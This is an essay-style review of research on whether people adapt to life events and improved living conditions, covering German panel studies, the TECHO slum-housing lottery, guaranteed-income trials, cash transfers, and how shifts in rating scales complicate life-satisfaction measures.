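Having a partner may affect life satisfaction more than the wedding does. In the German data analysed for *Life-Events, Adaptation, and SWB*, people who had a partner in 2008, 2012 and 2016 had an average life satisfaction of 7.27. Those who were single in 2008 but had a partner in the two later years averaged 7.30, while people without a partner in all three years averaged 6.70. Some of this gap is probably selection, because cheerful single people may find partners more easily. But people who had a partner in 2008 and none in the later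 years averaged 6.71, almost the same as the long-term single people, which is hard to explain by temperament alone. The excitement around the wedding fades, but a lasting gain of 0.2 to 0.5 points from having a partner seems plausible.

### Widowhood and divorce

Bereavement has a larger effect and takes longer to fade. Among 513 Germans who were widowed and did not remarry, Lucas and colleagues found that satisfaction was already 0.54 points below the baseline in the year before the death, when many were presumably caring for an ill spouse. Satisfaction averaged 0.86 points below the baseline from the year before the death through the year after, and 0.40 points below across all later years. A curve fitted to the yearly results starts about a point below the baseline and comes within 0.15 points of it by the eighth year. Women's satisfaction fell further than men's at first.

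These figures exclude the roughly one in ten widowed people whose marital status changed again, perhaps mostly through remarriage. If new partners helped them, the typical recovery was somewhat faster than the curve suggests. Either way, an eight-year recovery is much slower than the treadmill theory predicts, even if it is almost complete.

The findings on divorce conflict more clearly. HealthDay's *Emotional Pain of Divorce Lingers Long After Split* describes the psychologist Richard Lucas's study of 817 people who had married before the German panel began and later divorced. He used the years of marriage at least three years before the divorce as the baseline, and Diener and colleagues report that the loss of satisfaction was long-lasting. Zimmermann and Easterlin found that people returned to their baseline after separation or divorce, though this may not mean full recovery.

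Both findings can be true. A man might rate his life at 7.0 when he lives alone, 7.2 in the early years of his marriage and 7.0 after his divorce. He is then less satisfied than when he was married but as satisfied as when he was single. Zimmermann and Easterlin used the single years as their baseline, and only 151 people in their sample had divorced or separated, so they could have missed a modest lasting loss.

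Lucas and Clark report that people who later divorced were already less happy while single than people whose marriages lasted, so comparing divorced with married people exaggerates the effect of divorce. In *Life-Events, Adaptation, and SWB*, people who had lost or left a partner since 2012 averaged 6.36 in 2016, compared with 6.71 for those whose partnerships had ended earlier. The additional pain of a break-up apparently fades within a few years, but the disadvantage of having no partner remains until the person finds a new one.

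### Unemployment

People do not seem to get used to being unemployed. In *Lags and Leads in Life Satisfaction* (2008), Clark, Diener and colleagues found that Germans adapted to marriage, divorce, widowhood, the birth of a child and being laid off, but they found little evidence that men adapted to unemployment itself. A layoff is a single event that can recede into the past, while unemployment is ongoing.

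Household income is probably much of the reason unemployed people are less satisfied with their lives. In 2017, unemployed Germans were about a point less satisfied with their household income than people with jobs, and about 0.6 points less satisfied with their housing. According to *Life-Events, Adaptation, and SWB*, dissatisfaction with income explains most of the link between unemployment and life satisfaction. Work also gives people status, structure and purpose, which unemployment benefits do not replace.

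It is less certain whether unemployment still lowers people's satisfaction after they find a new job. Lucas and Clark summarise their 2004 study, in which satisfaction recovered only slightly after people returned to work and stayed below its original level. Later studies with better controls did not replicate this lasting effect, and *Life-Events, Adaptation, and SWB* attributes any that remains to lower income rather than psychological damage. The later studies are probably more reliable, since people who lose jobs may have been heading for lower satisfaction anyway, perhaps because of poor health or a declining industry.

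Returning to work is also a good test of whether people judge their lives mainly by comparison with the recent past. In Frederick and Loewenstein's formula, with a speed of adaptation of one half, someone whose circumstances fall from 7 to 3 for four years gets used to a level of about 3.25. If a new job then brings them back to 7, it should make them feel almost as good as losing the old one made them feel bad. But satisfaction rises after people find work without any honeymoon period above its normal level. The new job seems to help mainly because conditions are better, with little extra pleasure from the contrast.

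### Disability

Disability provides the clearest evidence against complete adaptation. Lucas followed people in German and British national panels for an average of seven years before and seven years after they became disabled. Diener and colleagues report that satisfaction fell moderately to severely and recovered very little. Among people officially certified as 100% disabled, satisfaction was 1.20 standard deviations below its earlier level. This gap is larger than the one between accident victims and controls in the 1978 lottery study.

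Andrew Oswald and the economist Nattavudh Powdthavee reached a more hopeful conclusion from British panel data in 2008. They estimated that people recover about 30% to 50% of the well-being they lose to disability, depending on its severity. Still, both studies found that most people don't adapt completely.

*Life-Events, Adaptation, and SWB* objects that many of the people in Lucas's study were old and that their health was still getting worse. Someone who loses a little more mobility each year might adapt to each loss and still become steadily less satisfied. The study is therefore a poor guide to what happens when a healthy 25-year-old loses a leg and then remains stable. Research on spinal injuries also suggests that satisfaction depends only partly on the medical facts. People paralyzed in all four limbs were about as satisfied with their lives as people paralyzed in the legs. The best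 predictors of satisfaction were having enough money and feeling healthy.

In 2014, Kathleen Bogart compared people born with a mobility disability with people who acquired one later. Those born with it were more satisfied with their lives. Among the others, satisfaction depended little on how long they had been disabled, although gradual adaptation should have raised it over the decades. *Life-Events, Adaptation, and SWB* proposes that people born with a disability form their idea of a good life around it, while people who become disabled later must revise their earlier plans and hopes, and may never fully do so.

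Bogart did not follow anyone over time, so her finding may have other explanations. For example, the people with acquired disabilities may have had more painful or progressive conditions. But the finding is consistent with evidence from mothers. Having a child with Down syndrome permanently lowered mothers' life satisfaction by about two-thirds of a standard deviation, while having a child with a cleft lip, which surgeons can repair, caused only temporary distress.

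Feelings may recover faster than people's judgements of their lives. Roxane Silver questioned people in the first weeks after a spinal injury. After one week, their negative emotions were stronger than their positive ones, but by the eighth week their positive emotions were stronger. Someone can therefore feel more positive than negative emotion two months after an accident and still, years later, consider their life much worse than it was before.

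### Five revisions to the treadmill

Because of results like these, Diener and colleagues proposed five revisions to the treadmill theory. They argued that set points are positive rather than neutral, since 80% of respondents in a large international survey said they were very or quite happy. They also argued that set points differ from person to person, partly because of temperament, and that each person has several. Over eight years in the Australian panel, changes in work satisfaction and marital satisfaction correlated at 0.48, so changes in one accounted for at most a quarter of the variation in changes in the other.

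The remaining revisions, that set points can change and that people differ in how far they adapt to the same event, are more damaging to the treadmill theory. Diener and colleagues also cite evidence that conditions matter, since a country's wealth and human rights record strongly predict how satisfied its people are. If people adapted completely, only recent growth would affect satisfaction, and long-standing wealth would make no difference. In the studies they cite, the level of wealth strongly predicted satisfaction, while growth had inconsistent effects. This is weaker evidence than following individuals, because countries differ in many ways besides wealth, including how people answer survey questions.

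Headey, who had helped develop set-point theory, was arguing by 2008 that the field needed a new theory, because set points could explain why most people's satisfaction stays the same but not why a substantial minority change for good. In several long panel studies, about 20% of people had large and lasting gains or losses in satisfaction. He first suggested that personality affects the odds of such changes, with outgoing people who seldom worry more likely to have a lasting rise and anxious, withdrawn people more likely to have a lasting fall. Later he gave more weight to choices, such as whom people marry, how they balance work and leisure, how active they are and what goals they pursue.

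Headey's evidence comes from people who made their own choices, so someone who began volunteering and became more satisfied may have started because they were already feeling better. The panel data are good evidence that lasting change happens, but much weaker evidence that a particular choice caused it.

### The reply from defenders of a set point

The psychologist Robert Cummins has defended a modified version of set-point theory. In his theory, which Luhmann and Intelisano summarise, each person has a biologically determined normal mood that the mind keeps within a range, much as the body regulates its temperature. One person's range might be 70 to 80 on a 100-point scale. Habituation, finding meaning in a misfortune, and the help of money and friends keep mood inside the range. A severe enough challenge can overwhelm these defences, and mood then falls until the system regains control.

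A range is easier to defend than a fixed point. Identical twins often differ in well-being, and a person could spend many years near the top or bottom of their range because of how they live. Cummins can also explain why unemployed people remain unhappy and then recover when they find work, since the challenge lasts as long as the unemployment. Fujita and Diener's results are also partly compatible with his view, since about three-quarters of people did not change significantly over 17 years.

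However, if any lasting drop counts as a failure of the defences, no drop could be evidence against the range. To make the theory testable, Cummins would need to specify in advance how wide a person's range is and how severe a challenge must be to overwhelm the defences. Lasting gains are also hard for him to explain, because a good marriage doesn't look like a failure of the defences. He could reply that people with lasting gains were below their range beforehand, but researchers could check this only if they had measured the range first.

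Luhmann and Intelisano point out that Headey and Cummins were mostly explaining different things, since Headey studied life satisfaction and Cummins's theory is about mood. People may return to their usual mood fairly automatically and still permanently change how they judge their lives. Life satisfaction is more stable than mood, which counts somewhat against this, but events do affect the two measures differently.

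### Which changes fade, and for whom

The widest survey of the evidence, *Subjective well-being and adaptation to life events* (Luhmann, Hofmann and colleagues, 2012), combined longitudinal data on 65,911 people from 188 publications. It covered four family events and four work events. Luhmann and colleagues found that most of these events had stronger and more consistent effects on life satisfaction than on affect, and that the two moved in opposite directions after childbirth. They also found that an event's apparent desirability does not predict how people will respond to it, which counts against the rule that people adapt to good things but not to bad ones.

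The table gives the German estimates for marriage and widowhood in standard deviations, which makes them easier to compare. Each estimate is divided by 1.55 points, the standard deviation that Lucas and colleagues found in the panel.

| Event | Baseline | Around the event | Second year onwards | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marriage | All years two or more before the wedding | +0.15 | 0.00 | Lucas and colleagues |
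| First marriage | Years without a live-in partner | +0.24 | +0.11 | Zimmermann and Easterlin |
| Widowhood | Married years two or more before the death | -0.56 | -0.26 | Lucas and colleagues |

The lasting loss from a 100% disability, at 1.20 standard deviations, is more than four times the average later loss from widowhood. People tend to adapt to events that end, such as a wedding or a layoff, but much less to conditions that continue to affect their days, such as a disability, unemployment or the lack of a partner. Widowhood is somewhere in between, since the grief fades but the partner's absence continues.

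Even summaries of the same research disagree about whether people adapt to divorce. Luhmann and Intelisano list it among the events to which people adapt within a few years, while *Repeated Bereavement Takes Its Toll on Subjective Well-Being* cites the 2012 meta-analysis as evidence of a sustained decline in well-being. The answer probably depends largely on whether the baseline includes the last unhappy years of the marriage.

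According to the recent paper *Buffering Effects of Physical Activity on Negative Life Events–Life Satisfaction Dynamics*, satisfaction tends to recover after events that people have no part in causing, but events such as job loss and divorce may shift the baseline. Dissatisfied people may also be more likely to lose jobs and partners, and those losses would then make them more dissatisfied. In that case, a stable low satisfaction score could reflect repeated misfortune rather than an inherited set point.

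These averages hide large differences between people. After marriage, the average change in satisfaction from the second year onwards was almost exactly zero, but the standard deviation across people was 0.98 points. If the changes follow a bell curve, about three in ten people ended up at least half a point more satisfied than before, and about as many ended up at least half a point less satisfied. Lucas and colleagues found that most of this variation was already visible around the wedding, and that people who reacted well then tended to stay happier for years.

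Marriage may not have caused all of that variation. Satisfaction changes over a decade even in people who experience no major life events, so without a comparison group, some of that ordinary change would look like a reaction to marriage. Personality has not reliably predicted who adapts, either. In one study, agreeable people recovered faster after becoming disabled, but Luhmann and Intelisano report that such findings do not replicate consistently. When researchers group people by how their satisfaction changes over time, the largest group often hardly changes, although the statistical method can exaggerate that group's size.

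Lucas and colleagues unexpectedly found that people who were less satisfied before they married gained more from marriage, both at first and in the long run. Some of them may have been recovering from a bad few years that happened to fall in the baseline. But the researchers suggest that a lonely person has more to gain from a companion than someone who already has many friends, and that a person with a wonderful marriage has more to lose when their partner dies.

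## Do the gains last when people are given better living conditions?

Marriage and job loss do not happen to people at random, so panel researchers have to estimate how satisfied someone would have been without them. In a few trials, an organisation improved the lives of some poor people, chosen at random, but not others. These trials come closest to what a superintelligence might do for everyone, although the improvements were far smaller.

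### A new house in a slum

TECHO, a Latin American charity, builds simple houses for families in slums. Each is a single 18-square-metre room with insulated pine or aluminium walls, a tin roof and a floor raised to keep out damp and floods. It has no kitchen, bathroom or running water. It costs less than $1,000, of which the family pays a tenth. The typical home in these slums had a dirt floor and walls of cardboard, tin and plastic.

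Galiani, Gertler and Undurraga (2015), in *The Half-Life of Happiness*, studied 2,373 very poor households in 74 settlements in El Salvador, Mexico and Uruguay. TECHO could not build for all of them, so it drew lots within each settlement and offered houses to 57%. Up to 15% of the winners could not afford their share of the cost, which in El Salvador was more than three months' income for one person. Galiani and colleagues still counted these families as winners, because dropping the poorest winners would have biased the comparison with the losers. The study's estimates are therefore slightly lower than the effect on families who moved in.

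TECHO built houses in two rounds, and survey firms then interviewed all of a country's participants at the same time. By then, families from the earlier round had owned their houses for 24 months on average, and families from the later round for 16. The table gives the share of losers who were satisfied or very satisfied, and how many percentage points higher the share was among winners.

| Satisfaction with | Losers | Winners after about 16 months | Winners after about 24 months |
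|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of life | 53% | +20 | +8 |
| Floor | 37% | +20 | +15 |
| Walls | 30% | +29 | +13 |
| Roof | 32% | +29 | +17 |
| Protection from rain | 29% | +25 | +13 |

The gain in satisfaction with life was 60% smaller in the later round. Measured in standard deviations, it fell by about half, from 0.48 after 16 months to 0.25 after 24. The remaining gain was still large. Galiani and colleagues calculate that it equalled the difference in satisfaction between slum dwellers whose monthly incomes differed by $125 per person, when the average income was $55. Based on the effect Lindqvist and colleagues found among Swedish lottery winners, it would take a prize of almost $700,000 to produce a gain of that size.

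That comparison is rough, partly because the question about life was unusual. It came last, after questions about the floor, walls, roof and rain, and one definition in the working paper refers to the family's quality of life "in that house". People who have just rated their roof probably give it more weight when they rate their lives, a kind of influence the OECD warns survey designers about. The trial may therefore overstate how much a house improves people's overall view of their lives. But winners and losers answered the same questions in the same order, so the wording and order would not explain why the gain shrank.

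### How certain the fading is

Nobody interviewed the same family at both 16 and 24 months, so the fading is a difference between settlements that got their houses at different times. TECHO did not choose the order at random. Galiani, Gertler and Undurraga (2018) explain in *Aspiration Adaptation in Resource-Constrained Environments* that it built first where its volunteers finished counting eligible families soonest. This could have favoured small settlements near the office, for example, but the researchers found no significant differences in distance, size, income or satisfaction beforehand. In both groups, 27% of people were satisfied with their lives before any building began.

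The 60% figure for how much of the gain faded is very uncertain. The 12-point drop has a standard error of 5, so the true drop could plausibly be as small as 2 points or large enough to wipe out nearly the whole gain. The pattern also differs between countries. In Mexico, the two rounds were five months apart, and the gain was 22 points in the later round and 8 in the earlier one. In Uruguay, they were ten months apart, and the gains were 13 and 6 points. If pleasure in a new house wore off at the same pace everywhere, the Uruguayans should have lost more of it. With a few hundred households per round in each country, the difference may be chance.

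Many losers in El Salvador did not answer the question about satisfaction with life. Galiani and colleagues filled in 84 missing answers as "satisfied", a cautious choice because it makes the houses look less beneficial. Without those answers, the gain is 26 points after 16 months and about 10 after 24, a similar proportional loss. According to the registry entry for *The Half-Life of Happiness* (Galiani, Gertler and Undurraga, 2017), the researchers registered the trial only in August 2017, more than five years after the last interviews. Unlike the Swedish economists, they had not publicly committed to their analysis in advance. However, all five kinds of satisfaction moved in the same direction, so it is unlikely that they just picked a flattering measure.

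The houses seem to have deteriorated little. Interviewers inspected them and found floors, roofs and windows about as good in the older houses as in the newer ones. The walls may have got slightly worse. Winners' advantage in the share of rooms with good walls was 20 points in the later round, where the houses were newer, and 14 in the earlier one, a difference of borderline statistical significance. Some of the lost satisfaction with walls may therefore reflect worse walls. Incomes, possessions and working hours did not differ between winners and losers in either round, so the winners had not become poorer.

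Changes among the losers may explain part of the fading. About a quarter of them were satisfied with their lives before construction, and about half were at the later interview, although they had received nothing. Galiani and colleagues do not explain this rise. They argue that losing the draw did not frustrate people, since no kind of satisfaction fell among losers. But if satisfaction was rising for some other reason, disappointment could have slowed the rise without reversing it.

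Some evidence suggests that the losers reacted to their neighbours' houses. After 16 months, they were 56% more likely than winners to hope to upgrade their homes. After 24 months, this difference had disappeared, although the losers had not improved their homes. Galiani and colleagues conclude that the losers gave up these hopes because they were too poor to act on them. If losing the draw also made people less satisfied for a year or so, the satisfaction gap between winners and losers would have narrowed as the losers recovered, even if the winners remained just as pleased with their houses. Testing this would require similar settlements where nobody received a house, which the trial did not include.

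The winners' satisfaction might have faded because they got used to their homes or because they began to judge them by a higher standard. Habituation seems more likely, because a higher standard should have made more of them want something better, and their hopes did not change. This evidence is indirect, though, since a family can find its one room inadequate without having any hope of upgrading it.

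### The disagreement about satisfaction with the house

The chapter *Life-Events, Adaptation, and SWB* reports that the trial's gain in satisfaction with the house persisted, while the gain in satisfaction with life disappeared within about 28 months. The working paper contradicts the claim about the house, since the gains in satisfaction with walls, roof and rain protection were 41% to 55% smaller in the earlier round. The gain for floors was a quarter smaller, which could be chance. Winners did remain much more satisfied with their houses than losers were, so the chapter is right only in that weaker sense.

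The 28-month figure is a forecast. Galiani, Gertler and Undurraga (2018), in the journal version of *The Half-Life of Happiness*, again report that 60% of the gain had gone after eight more months. They then fitted a model in which the effect decays by 20% a month, and predicted that it would be gone after 28 months. No one observed the gain reaching zero, because the interviews took place between 17 and 27 months after families received their houses, according to IPA's *Slum Housing Upgrading In El Salvador, Mexico and Uruguay*, a summary by the research organisation that ran the Mexican part of the trial.

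Forecasts from two averages depend almost entirely on the assumed shape of the curve. The gain was 20 points at 16 months and 8 points at 24 months. If it falls in a straight line, it reaches zero at about 29 months. If it shrinks by the same percentage every month, about 11%, 5 points remain at 28 months. It could also level off permanently at 6 or 7 points, like the constant $C$ in Frederick and Loewenstein's formula. All three curves fit the averages equally well, and only a later interview could show which is right. The existing data show only partial adaptation.

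### Germans who moved home

Most people who move home are not slum dwellers, and they choose when to move. *Life-Events, Adaptation, and SWB* describes a study in which Nakazato and Schimmack followed about 3,700 people in the German panel from five years before a move to five years after it. Satisfaction with housing rose and stayed above its earlier level, but life satisfaction hardly changed at any point. *The relationship between size of living space and subjective well-being* reports that when people moved to get more space, their satisfaction with housing rose, dipped slightly and then levelled out, while their well-being did not improve.

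As with marriage, whether the gain lasts depends on the baseline. Wolbring (2017), in *Home Sweet Home! Does Moving Have (Lasting) Effects on Housing Satisfaction?*, used the same German panel and found that housing satisfaction drops sharply just before people move. It rises after the move, then declines, and within about two years it returns to its level from several years before the move, which is still higher than in the years immediately before it. People who moved because of the home itself kept part of the gain, but those who moved because of a life event such as marriage did not.

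Clark and Diaz-Serrano (2021), in *The Long-run Effects of Housing on Well-Being*, used 32 years of data from the panel. They analysed moving and buying separately, because tenants can buy the flats they already rent without moving. They found very little adaptation in housing satisfaction even after five years, but the effects on life satisfaction were mostly small or temporary. They suggest that Wolbring's finding of full adaptation came from analyses that did not adjust for people's other circumstances, and that his adjusted analyses showed only partial adaptation.

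There were two exceptions for life satisfaction. It rose lastingly among tenants who bought a different home and moved into it, and fell lastingly among owners who went back to renting. Since people often buy when their finances are going well and sell after divorcing or falling into debt, the home may be only part of the cause.

Better housing improved life satisfaction among slum dwellers but not among Germans. *Life-Events, Adaptation, and SWB* suggests that people stop noticing their housing, so when they rate their whole lives they think of their relationships, work and health instead. In the German panel, satisfaction with housing has a negligible influence on life satisfaction. A leaking roof and a dirt floor are harder to ignore, and interviewers had just asked the slum dwellers about them. Costs may also explain some of the difference. A German who moves to a better flat usually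 pays more every month, which could cancel the benefit, while a slum family paid about $100 once.

### A thousand dollars a month

A benefactor can give people money instead of choosing an improvement for them. *Does Income Affect Health?* (Miller, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) examines a trial in Texas and Illinois in which two charities paid 1,000 people $1,000 a month for three years, with no conditions. Another 2,000 people received $50 a month. The participants were aged 21 to 40 and had low incomes. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) reports that the average household had earned about $29,900 in 2019, so the payments raised its income by 40%. More than 95% of participants answered the main surveys, so drop-outs are unlikely to have distorted the results.

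In the first year, recipients felt much less stress and psychological distress than people on $50 a month. By the second year, this difference had disappeared. Miller and colleagues can rule out an average improvement in mental health of more than 0.03 standard deviations over the three years. Vivalt and colleagues found that subjective well-being also rose in the first year and then returned to the level of the comparison group.

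The trial is strong evidence that the early relief did not last, but it does not contradict the lottery research. The payments totaled $36,000 per person, which at the Swedish rate would raise life satisfaction by only about 0.013 standard deviations, too little for this trial to detect. The first-year improvement was surprisingly large, given how little of it remained a year later.

Hedonic adaptation is an obvious explanation for the fading, but the COVID-19 pandemic is another. The payments began in November 2020, when many people were losing work and an extra $1,000 may have relieved more stress. The money would have mattered less as the emergency passed, even if nobody had got used to it. Because all the recipients started together, the trial cannot separate the effect of the first year of payments from that of the worst year of the pandemic. The housing trial does not have this problem,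 because people interviewed in the same month had owned their houses for different lengths of time.

Recipients also knew that the payments would end after three years. Worry about this probably does not explain why the benefit had gone by the second year, when at least twelve payments remained, though it could have spoiled the final months. But people who know that an income is temporary have less reason to move to a better neighbourhood or leave a bad job, so the money may have led to fewer changes that could permanently improve their lives.

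The most serious rival explanation is that the recipients' circumstances may not have stayed better. At first, recipients were much better able than the comparison group to afford the food they needed, but by the end of the trial this advantage had disappeared, as had their advantage in wider financial health. They had spent nearly all the money each month or used it to work less, so they had saved little. For every dollar received, the household's other income fell by about 28 cents. Some recipients may have taken on higher rent or car payments, which would have left them as short of money at the end of the month as before. US prices also rose by nearly a fifth over the three years, so the last payment bought less than the first.

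If that is what happened, the gains did not fade through adaptation, which is a weakening response to a lasting improvement. But this is uncertain, because people who report trouble affording food may have come to expect better food. Scale shift could also lower people's ratings when their feelings had not fallen. The American trial is therefore weaker evidence of adaptation than the housing trial, where inspectors could see that the improvement had lasted.

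Recipients worked one or two hours a week less than the comparison group, and their partners cut their hours by about as much. Recipients spent the largest share of their extra time on leisure. This slight increase in free time was apparently not enough to keep well-being higher. A change this small is a poor guide to what would happen if people no longer had to work at all.

### Cash in poorer countries

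Cash may do more for people who are poorer than the American participants. Joel McGuire, Caspar Kaiser and Anders Bach-Mortensen (2022) combined 45 studies of cash transfers in low- and middle-income countries, covering about 117,000 people. After an average of two years, recipients' well-being and mental health were about 0.1 standard deviations better than those of comparison groups, so poor people's gains do not generally vanish within a year. Larger transfers had larger effects. The average gain is small, but it is more than three times the largest average gain in mental health consistent with the American data.

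An average at two years cannot show how much larger the gain was at the start. Galiani and colleagues note that Mexican programmes giving cash to poor families and pensions to older people reduced depression, but none of the studies of this kind they reviewed tested whether the effects weakened over time.

Ryan Dwyer and Elizabeth Dunn's *Wealth redistribution promotes happiness* (2022) compared rich and poor recipients directly. Anonymous donors gave $10,000 each to 200 people in seven countries, who had three months to spend it, while 100 others received nothing. The money made people happier, and those in the lower-income countries gained about three times as much as those in the higher-income ones. Recipients were still happier than the comparison group after six months, but that is a short follow-up. The housing trial's first comparison came after 16 months, and the American benefit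 lasted about a year. The study is therefore good evidence that money increases happiness more for poor people, but not that the effect lasts longer for them.

### Whether meeting basic needs makes gains last

Frederick and Loewenstein, and the sociologist Ruut Veenhoven, proposed that people do not adapt to changes in the necessities of survival. If so, providing food, shelter and safety should make people lastingly happier, while providing a second bathroom should not. The housing trial tested this idea directly and is evidence against its strongest form, because very poor people adapted at least partly to better shelter. Winners who started with better houses or higher incomes than their neighbours did not adapt detectably faster than other winners, although the estimates were too imprecise to exclude a moderate difference.

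The evidence still fits a weaker version of the idea, in which poor people also adapt but are left with a larger gain. Two years after getting a house, slum dwellers were still a quarter of a standard deviation more satisfied with their lives, while the German movers had hardly gained. In the American trial, people who had been skipping medical care because of its cost were the only group whose estimated health and mental health improved, though the improvement was not statistically significant.

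TECHO also may not have met a basic need at all. The families still had no plumbing, many lived on contaminated land, and their incomes had not changed. Someone who no longer worries about rain may begin to worry more about clean water. A trial that improved water, income, safety and housing together could have quite different results, and a superintelligence would presumably improve more than housing.

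Other studies of housing for poor people also found gains but did not test how long they lasted. *Housing, Health, and Happiness* (Cattaneo, Galiani and colleagues, 2009) found that replacing dirt floors with cement in poor Mexican homes made adults more satisfied with their lives and lowered their scores for depression and stress. *Material resources and well-being* (Norwegian School of Economics, 2022) found that winners of a housing lottery in Ethiopia became much wealthier and reported higher life satisfaction and less financial distress, but winning did not reduce their psychological distress on average. Better housing may thus improve how people judge their lives more than how they feel, as the Swedish lottery money seems to have done.

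The longest follow-up comes from Moving to Opportunity, an American experiment that helped poor families move to less poor neighbourhoods. Galiani and colleagues write that after 10 to 15 years, a fall of 13 percentage points in a neighbourhood's poverty rate had raised well-being by as much as an extra $250 a month per person would. The comparison group's average income was about $400 a month per person. A less poor neighbourhood may be safer and quieter every day, which would make it an ongoing benefit, like having a partner, rather than a one-time event, like a wedding.

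Better housing can also improve health and safety. IPA reports that childhood diarrhoea fell by 27% among TECHO families in El Salvador and Mexico, from about 15% of children to 11%, and that winners in El Salvador felt safer at home and about leaving their children there. Even if a mother stops noticing her dry floor within two years, her children are still ill less often.

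## Does happiness fade, or do people start using the scale differently?

Ruth rated her life a 7 when she lived in a damp flat, and a 7 again three years after she moved out. She could still be happier every day than she was before, because her idea of a 10 may have changed. A 10 might once have meant any dry flat with a second room, and now mean a house by the sea and early retirement. In that case, a researcher comparing the two ratings could wrongly conclude that the new home had no lasting effect.

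A person's rating can also change when their feelings have not. If Ruth visits a rich cousin and comes home with a grander idea of the best possible life, she may lower her rating to 6 while enjoying her garden as much as before. A man who loses the use of his legs might see his rating recover from 4 to 6 because he now expects less from life, even though he feels no better.

In Frederick and Loewenstein's formula, Ruth really does feel less pleased when her standard rises. Under scale shift, her feeling depends on the home alone, and her standard matters only when she turns the feeling into a number. Prati and Senik (2026), in *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?*, show that the two accounts predict the same answers, so yearly ratings alone cannot tell them apart. They describe the scale as

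$$LS = \frac{h-k}{d}$$

where $LS$ is the rating a person gives and $h$ is how satisfied they are, measured in points of the original scale. $k$ is the satisfaction that now counts as zero, and $d$ is the number of old points that each new point covers. Suppose someone's $h$ is 8. If the whole scale moves up by 2 points, they will report 6. If only the top moves up, so that each point covers 1.1 old ones, they will report 7.3.

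People seem to fit scales to the range they have in mind. Prati and Senik describe an experiment in which Bernard van Praag and colleagues asked people to attach ages to labels running from "young" to "old". Participants divided the lifespan at the time into five equal steps of 15 years. If lifespans doubled, people would presumably give a 50-year-old a younger label, even though the age was the same.

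### Asking people to rate their past

One way to detect scale shift is to ask people how satisfied they used to be and compare their answers with what they said at the time. Suppose Ruth rated her satisfaction a 7 last year and a 7 today, but now rates last year a 6. If she remembers correctly, her scale has become stricter by a point.

Kaiser, in *Using Memories to Assess the Intrapersonal Comparability of Wellbeing Reports*, applied this idea to the British panel, which asked people each year whether they were more satisfied, less satisfied or about as satisfied as a year earlier. He found that people usually became more demanding in their ratings when something raised their satisfaction, and less demanding when something lowered it. People who lose a job, for example, become less satisfied but also give a higher rating to the same level of satisfaction, so their ratings understate the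 drop. Unemployment and widowhood shifted the scale especially strongly. Correcting for these shifts generally did not change whether an event was found to raise or lower satisfaction, or whether its effect was statistically significant.

Prati and Senik used recalled ratings, which also show how far the scale has moved. In 1959, Americans rated their lives at 6.58 on average on a ladder from 0, the worst possible life for them, to 10, the best. In 1964, a new sample rated their lives five years earlier at 5.92 and their present lives at 6.81. If the 1964 sample remembered correctly, people rated the same life 0.66 points lower in 1964 than in 1959. On the 1959 scale, the 1964 sample's present lives would have averaged about 7.5.

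That reasoning fails if people remember the past as worse than it was. To measure this error, Prati and Senik asked 1,647 Americans to rate their lives and, two weeks later, to rate how their lives had been at the time of the first survey. The second ratings were 0.12 points lower on average, and two weeks is probably too short for people to change how they use the scale by much. Prati and Senik therefore attributed 0.12 points of each gap to faulty memory and the rest to changes in how people use the scale.

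This assumes that memory is as biased over five years as over two weeks. The researchers tested the assumption by asking 557 Britons to recall their income bracket, and found that the average error was the same after one year as after two. But people can look up or work out their past income, unlike their past satisfaction. The economist Richard Easterlin has argued that people asked about past satisfaction recall their circumstances and judge them by today's standards. A woman who earned half as much five years ago may conclude that she was unhappy then. Her circumstances hardly change in two weeks, so a two-week test could miss most of this bias.

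Prati and Senik's own earlier paper, *Feeling Good or Feeling Better?* (2020), gives more reason for doubt. It examined 111,894 answers from 20,269 people in the British panel. Only about 46% of the answers about change matched the difference between that year's rating and the last. Among people who gave a 6 in both years but said their satisfaction had changed, 91% said it had risen, while people with low ratings tended to exaggerate how much things had worsened. Since most people rate their lives fairly highly, this bias alone would make a population seem to improve every year. The satisfied people who exaggerated their progress had not had unusual pay rises, which counts against Easterlin's explanation, though he was writing about periods of five years or more.

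The method gives its most persuasive results in bad times. Ukrainians' average rating was the same in 2023, during the Russian invasion, as in 2018, but their recalled ratings imply that satisfaction had fallen by about two points. In Germany and France, ratings held steady or rose in 2020, the first year of the pandemic, while people's recollections suggest it was worse than earlier years. It is hard to believe that an invasion left people as satisfied as before, so some scale shift in Ukraine seems likely. But millions of Ukrainians had left the country by 2023, so the two samples may not be comparable, and people asked about 2020 may recall that it was a terrible year for everyone rather than how they felt themselves.

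The correction also changes the estimated effects of life events. This table shows how many points West Germans' satisfaction changed in the year of an event, from 1985 to 1987.

| Event | Ratings as given | Corrected, if the whole scale moves | Corrected, if only the top moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marriage | +0.21 | +0.39 | +0.62 |
| Birth of a child | -0.15 | +0.05 | +0.20 |
| Becoming unemployed | -0.84 | -0.74 | -0.50 |
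| Leaving unemployment | +0.92 | +1.04 | +1.92 |
| Bereavement | -0.60 | -0.80 | -0.04 |

Prati and Senik point out that life events explain one and a half to two times as much of the variation in corrected ratings as in the original ones. However, the corrected ratings depend heavily on assumptions about how the scale moved. Assuming that only the top moved implies that losing a spouse barely affects satisfaction, which is implausible, though the sample included only 70 bereavements.

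A simpler method is to ask people whether they are more or less satisfied than before. Kaiser and Prati (2025), in *Why you should measure subjective changes*, found that life events explained 4 to 12 times as much of the variation in answers to this question as in the differences between yearly ratings. On average, Britons who said they were more satisfied had gained about £100 a month in income, while those who said they were less satisfied had gained nothing. This suggests that people notice changes that a coarse scale misses. But someone who has just been promoted may reason that they must be more satisfied, even if they don't feel it, and any method that asks people to compare the present with the past has this weakness.

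### Testing the scale with shades of grey

Calibration questions don't rely on memory. They have the same correct answer for everybody, so if people answer them differently, they must be using the scale differently. In *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023) asked 3,358 American online workers to rate their own well-being and such things as how dark a circle was, from 0 to 100. They also used vignettes, short descriptions of imaginary people whose lives respondents rated.

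People who gave higher numbers to the circles and vignettes also tended to give higher numbers to their own lives, and people who used more of the scale for one used more of it for the other. Roughly three-fifths of the differences in how people used the scale showed up whatever the question was about. After correcting for these differences and for random error, Benjamin and colleagues estimated that the variance in people's well-being was less than half the variance in their answers. The correction hardly changed which groups appeared more satisfied with their lives, but it did change several results about anxiety.

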